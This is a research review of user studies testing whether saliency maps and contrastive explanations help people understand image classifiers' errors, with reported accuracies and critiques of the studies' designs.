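Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed online crowd workers photographs that an ImageNet classifier had misclassified. The workers saw the true label and had to pick out the classifier's wrong label from five options. The other four were chosen at random from ImageNet's other classes.

Some workers also saw five maps of each photograph. Three came from extremal perturbation, a mask search for a region of fixed size that preserves the classifier's output. The regions covered 20, 40 and 50 percent of the image. Of the other two maps, one came from Grad-CAM and one from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the image.

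Workers guessed worse when they saw the maps, although maps that explained the classifier's behaviour should have helped them. In the first experiment, accuracy was 0.81 without maps and 0.73 with them. This experiment had two weaknesses. Most workers took part in both conditions, and each condition used a different set of 100 photographs. The set shown without maps had more errors between similar-looking classes, which were the easiest to guess, but this explains only a little of the gap. With the same mix of errors as the other set, accuracy without maps would still have been 0.79.

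The second experiment was stricter. Shen and Huang used 200 new photographs, showed the same ones in both conditions and kept the two groups of workers separate. Accuracy was 0.73 without maps and 0.63 with them, based on 1,000 guesses in each condition. They also sorted the errors by likely cause:

| Likely cause of the error | Photographs | Accuracy without maps | Accuracy with maps |
|---|---|---|---|
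| The classes look similar | 112 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| The model used only part of the object | 44 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| The model chose another object in the picture | 20 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| The model relied on the background or scene | 18 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet's label was wrong | 6 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

Only the falls for similar classes and backgrounds were statistically significant, and the falls for these two types were also significant in the first experiment. Similar classes made up more than half of the photographs and accounted for nearly all of the overall fall.

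### What the fall in accuracy can prove

The result for similar classes fits the argument for naming a competing class. If a classifier labels a tiger shark "hammerhead", a map for "hammerhead" may mostly highlight the body and fins, which both species have. Workers would then learn from the map that the classifier responded to a shark, which they could have guessed from the true label. A map of what favoured "hammerhead" over "tiger shark" might have directed them to the head.

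But Shen and Huang didn't test a contrastive map, so their results can't show that one would have helped. Shared evidence could explain why a map was useless, but not why it made people's guesses worse. It also doesn't obviously explain the background errors. In one example, the classifier labelled a bathroom "shower curtain" although no curtain was visible, so a single-class map that highlighted the bathroom should have been a good clue.

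The design of the task may have contributed to the harm. If the true label is "tiger shark" and the options are "hammerhead" and four unrelated objects, the answer is obvious and a map can only distract from it. Shen and Huang acknowledge that showing all the maps together may have made each one less effective. They also suggest that the methods may work poorly on images the classifier mislabels, or that saliency maps may be a poor way to convey the information.

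A better test would use wrong options that resemble the true class, and compare people who see no map, a single-class map or a contrastive map. Researchers could first check whether the maps contain the necessary information. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) do this in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* by training a machine-learning model on the material that participants would see. If such a model could find the wrong label from contrastive maps but not from single-class ones, the contrastive maps would contain useful information that the single-class ones lack, although people might still be unable to read it.

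### Noticing that a model relies on snow

The husky and wolf study by Ribeiro and colleagues had a much better result, but it tested whether people could find a fault in a model, not whether they could explain one error. The 27 students saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. The two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said how they thought the model told the animals apart, then answered again after seeing the same images with LIME's maps. The number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25.

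There was no comparison group, so some students might have noticed the snow on a second look even without maps. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by giving each crowd worker one kind of map or none. They used a similar husky and wolf model. In each of three sessions, the workers studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images without maps. The model was wrong on half the images, so telling a husky from a wolf did not help.

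By the third session, workers who had trained without maps predicted the model's behavior correctly 63 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for those who had trained with Grad-CAM and 78 percent for those who had trained with occlusion. Another group, who saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of the image and were unrelated to the model, scored 61 percent, so the real maps didn't help merely by giving workers something extra to look at.

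Both studies suited single-class maps. They used only two classes, so a map of one class's probability already showed the comparison with the other. The misleading cue was also easy to recognise once a map had highlighted it, because snow is plainly not part of a wolf. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, question whether the LIME result would apply to models with many classes and less obvious faults.

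Another of Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments has the same limitation, because it also used a two-class model whose faults were easy to recognise. In it, crowd workers improved a classifier that sorted texts into "Christianity" and "atheism". LIME showed them the words behind the classifier's predictions, and they deleted those that seemed irrelevant to religion.

Alqaraawi and colleagues tested a network that could report several objects in one photograph, so its classes didn't have to compete. They asked 64 people to predict whether it would detect a cat or a horse in 14 new images. For each image, participants could study 12 similar examples. Half saw these examples with maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, and half saw them without maps. Accuracy was 60.7 percent with maps and 55.1 percent without, a difference of less than one image per person.

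### Two foxes that look alike

Colin and colleagues repeated their experiment with an ImageNet-trained network and two classes it often confuses, the kit fox and the red fox. None of the six methods they tested helped. In the third session, workers predicted the network's output correctly 59 percent of the time if they had trained without maps, 54 percent with Grad-CAM and 55 percent with occlusion, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

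One possible reason is that this network had 1,000 classes, so a map for "kit fox" was no longer automatically a comparison with "red fox". Another, proposed by Colin and colleagues, is that a map shows where the important evidence is but not what it is. Someone who learns that the ears mattered still doesn't know whether the network responded to their width or to how pointed they were.

To support this, they measured how similar the two classes' highlighted regions looked. Across their experiments, maps helped less when those regions looked more alike. Scores on the deletion test didn't predict which maps would help, and if anything the more faithful maps were slightly less useful.

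A contrastive map could help decide between the two explanations. If people struggle because the comparison is missing, they should do better with a map of the kit fox logit minus the red fox logit. If they struggle because maps show only locations, the new map might still highlight the ears without showing what about them matters. An altered image in which the ears change shape would then be more useful.

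### Comparing maps for several classes

People can also compare separate maps for each class, as Selvaraju and colleagues did when they studied VGG-16's mistakes. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested how well this works for non-experts. They showed crowd workers a photograph with four maps, one for each of four possible classes, and left out the class names so the workers had to rely on the maps. The workers chose the class they thought was correct and the class they thought the model had predicted.

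The maps came from Grad-CAM and from BagNet, a network that adds up the evidence for each class from small patches of the image. These are the results for photographs of birds, where guessing would give 25 percent:

| Question | Maps | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which class is correct? | Grad-CAM | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Which class is correct? | BagNet | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| Which class did the model predict? | Grad-CAM | 69.2% | 53.6% |
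| Which class did the model predict? | BagNet | 50.4% | 30.0% |

When the model was wrong, the Grad-CAM maps helped people identify its prediction about half the time, but people did no better than guessing at finding the correct class. On ImageNet photographs, they identified the prediction 36 percent of the time and the correct class 30 percent of the time. So the maps could give people some idea of what the model had done without helping them correct it.

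The BagNet result is more surprising, because BagNet always predicts the class whose map has the highest total. The maps therefore contained the answer to the second question, but people rarely found it when the model was wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that the maps for the leading classes look too similar for people to tell apart. They didn't try subtracting one map from another, which might make small differences easier to see.

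In a separate task, workers saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM, they accepted 72 percent of the correct bird predictions and 67 percent of the wrong ones. A map for the predicted class was therefore a poor way to detect errors. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how many wrong predictions people would have accepted without them.

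### Rating two maps side by side

In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) showed participants two maps for each misclassified photograph of an animal, one for the true class and one for the predicted class. Participants rated how far they agreed that the maps justified the mistake, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). About 20 to 25 people answered each survey.

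The nine methods received almost the same average rating, from 3.11 to 3.38. Contrastive excitation backpropagation, which counts evidence for the chosen class as positive and evidence for all other classes as negative, came seventh with 3.15. This is weak evidence about the value of contrast, because the study didn't test ordinary excitation backpropagation, and the contrast was with all other classes instead of the one involved in the error.

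Ratings also don't show whether people understood the mistake. In another of Samuel and colleagues' experiments, participants picked which of four maps was for the true class. With FullGrad, a gradient method that had the second-highest rating for justifying errors, they chose correctly 24 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. Grad-CAM did best with 44 percent, and the contrastive method was second with 36 percent.

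### A review of 68 studies

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 studies of how saliency maps affect people's performance. Of the 47 that compared maps with no maps, 26 found a benefit, 14 found harm and 33 found no effect, with many studies counted more than once because their results were mixed. The counts don't reflect how large the effects were, and only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis.

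How much the maps helped depended largely on the task. They most consistently helped people find biases and other faults in a model. They didn't help people understand why a model confused similar classes, although this finding comes from only a few studies, including those by Shen and Huang and by Colin and colleagues. When people had to classify images themselves, maps tended to help only if the model's prediction was correct. If the prediction was wrong, a map could lead them to accept it.

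Müller suggests that maps help with errors caused by misleading backgrounds but not with those caused by similar classes. But in Shen and Huang's study, maps made background errors harder to guess. The difference may come from the tasks. Ribeiro and colleagues' students could look for something that recurred across ten images, whereas Shen and Huang's workers had to infer a specific label from one photograph.

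Müller explains the mixed results much as Colin and colleagues do, saying that maps help when it is enough to know which part of the image influenced the model's output. Several studies added information about what the model had detected there, such as similar images from its training data, and all found that this worked better than a map alone. Müller cautions that researchers often design such comparisons to show the advantages of their own new method. Müller doesn't analyse whether naming a competing class made a difference.

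People can also learn from maps. In two studies that Müller describes, people who received maps as feedback while practising telling similar classes apart did better on a later test. Colin and colleagues asked people to predict how a model would sort two families of leaves. In the third session, those who had trained with SmoothGrad maps were right 86 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who had trained without maps.

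### Learning from a contrast

Direct comparisons of contrastive and single-class explanations have used text instead of images. In Yin and Neubig's test with language models, making erasure contrastive raised the accuracy of students' guesses about the model's choice by only 1.5 percentage points. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 628 people, in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, but they measured whether people learned the task rather than whether they understood the model.

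Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people, such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommended pilates for her. The ordinary explanation listed every reason for this choice, including that pilates is low-intensity and that people can do it indoors in a group. The contrastive explanation presented resistance training as the exercise many people would choose, and gave only the reason pilates was better, which was flexibility. A model trained on other people's choices predicted this alternative, and GPT-4 wrote the explanations.

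Each participant answered five questions alone, then 14 with the AI's help (except for one group that had no AI), then five more alone. The table shows accuracy on the last five, adjusted for the first five, and how often people followed the AI when it was wrong:

| Condition | Accuracy afterwards | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.32 | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Contrast with the predicted human answer | 0.47 | 0.58 |
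| Contrast with a random answer | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer | 0.43 | 0.59 |

People learned significantly more when the explanation compared the AI's choice with a likely human answer than when it only justified that choice. The gain was 0.08, less than half a question out of five. Comparing the AI's choice with a random alternative produced almost the same result as only justifying it, which suggests that which alternative is used matters more than whether there is one. However, the difference between using a likely human answer and a random alternative was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

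Contrastive explanations didn't help people detect the AI's errors. People followed wrong advice about as often with every type of explanation. On questions where the AI's advice was wrong, people who received it answered correctly 14 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people without an AI.

The design made these errors especially hard to detect. The simulated AI answered four of the 14 questions incorrectly, and each time the predicted alternative was also wrong, so people saw a comparison between two wrong answers. With images, this would be like explaining why a photograph of a tiger shark shows a hammerhead rather than a great white. Buçinca and colleagues suggest testing whether people would still follow the AI as often if the alternative were better than its recommendation.
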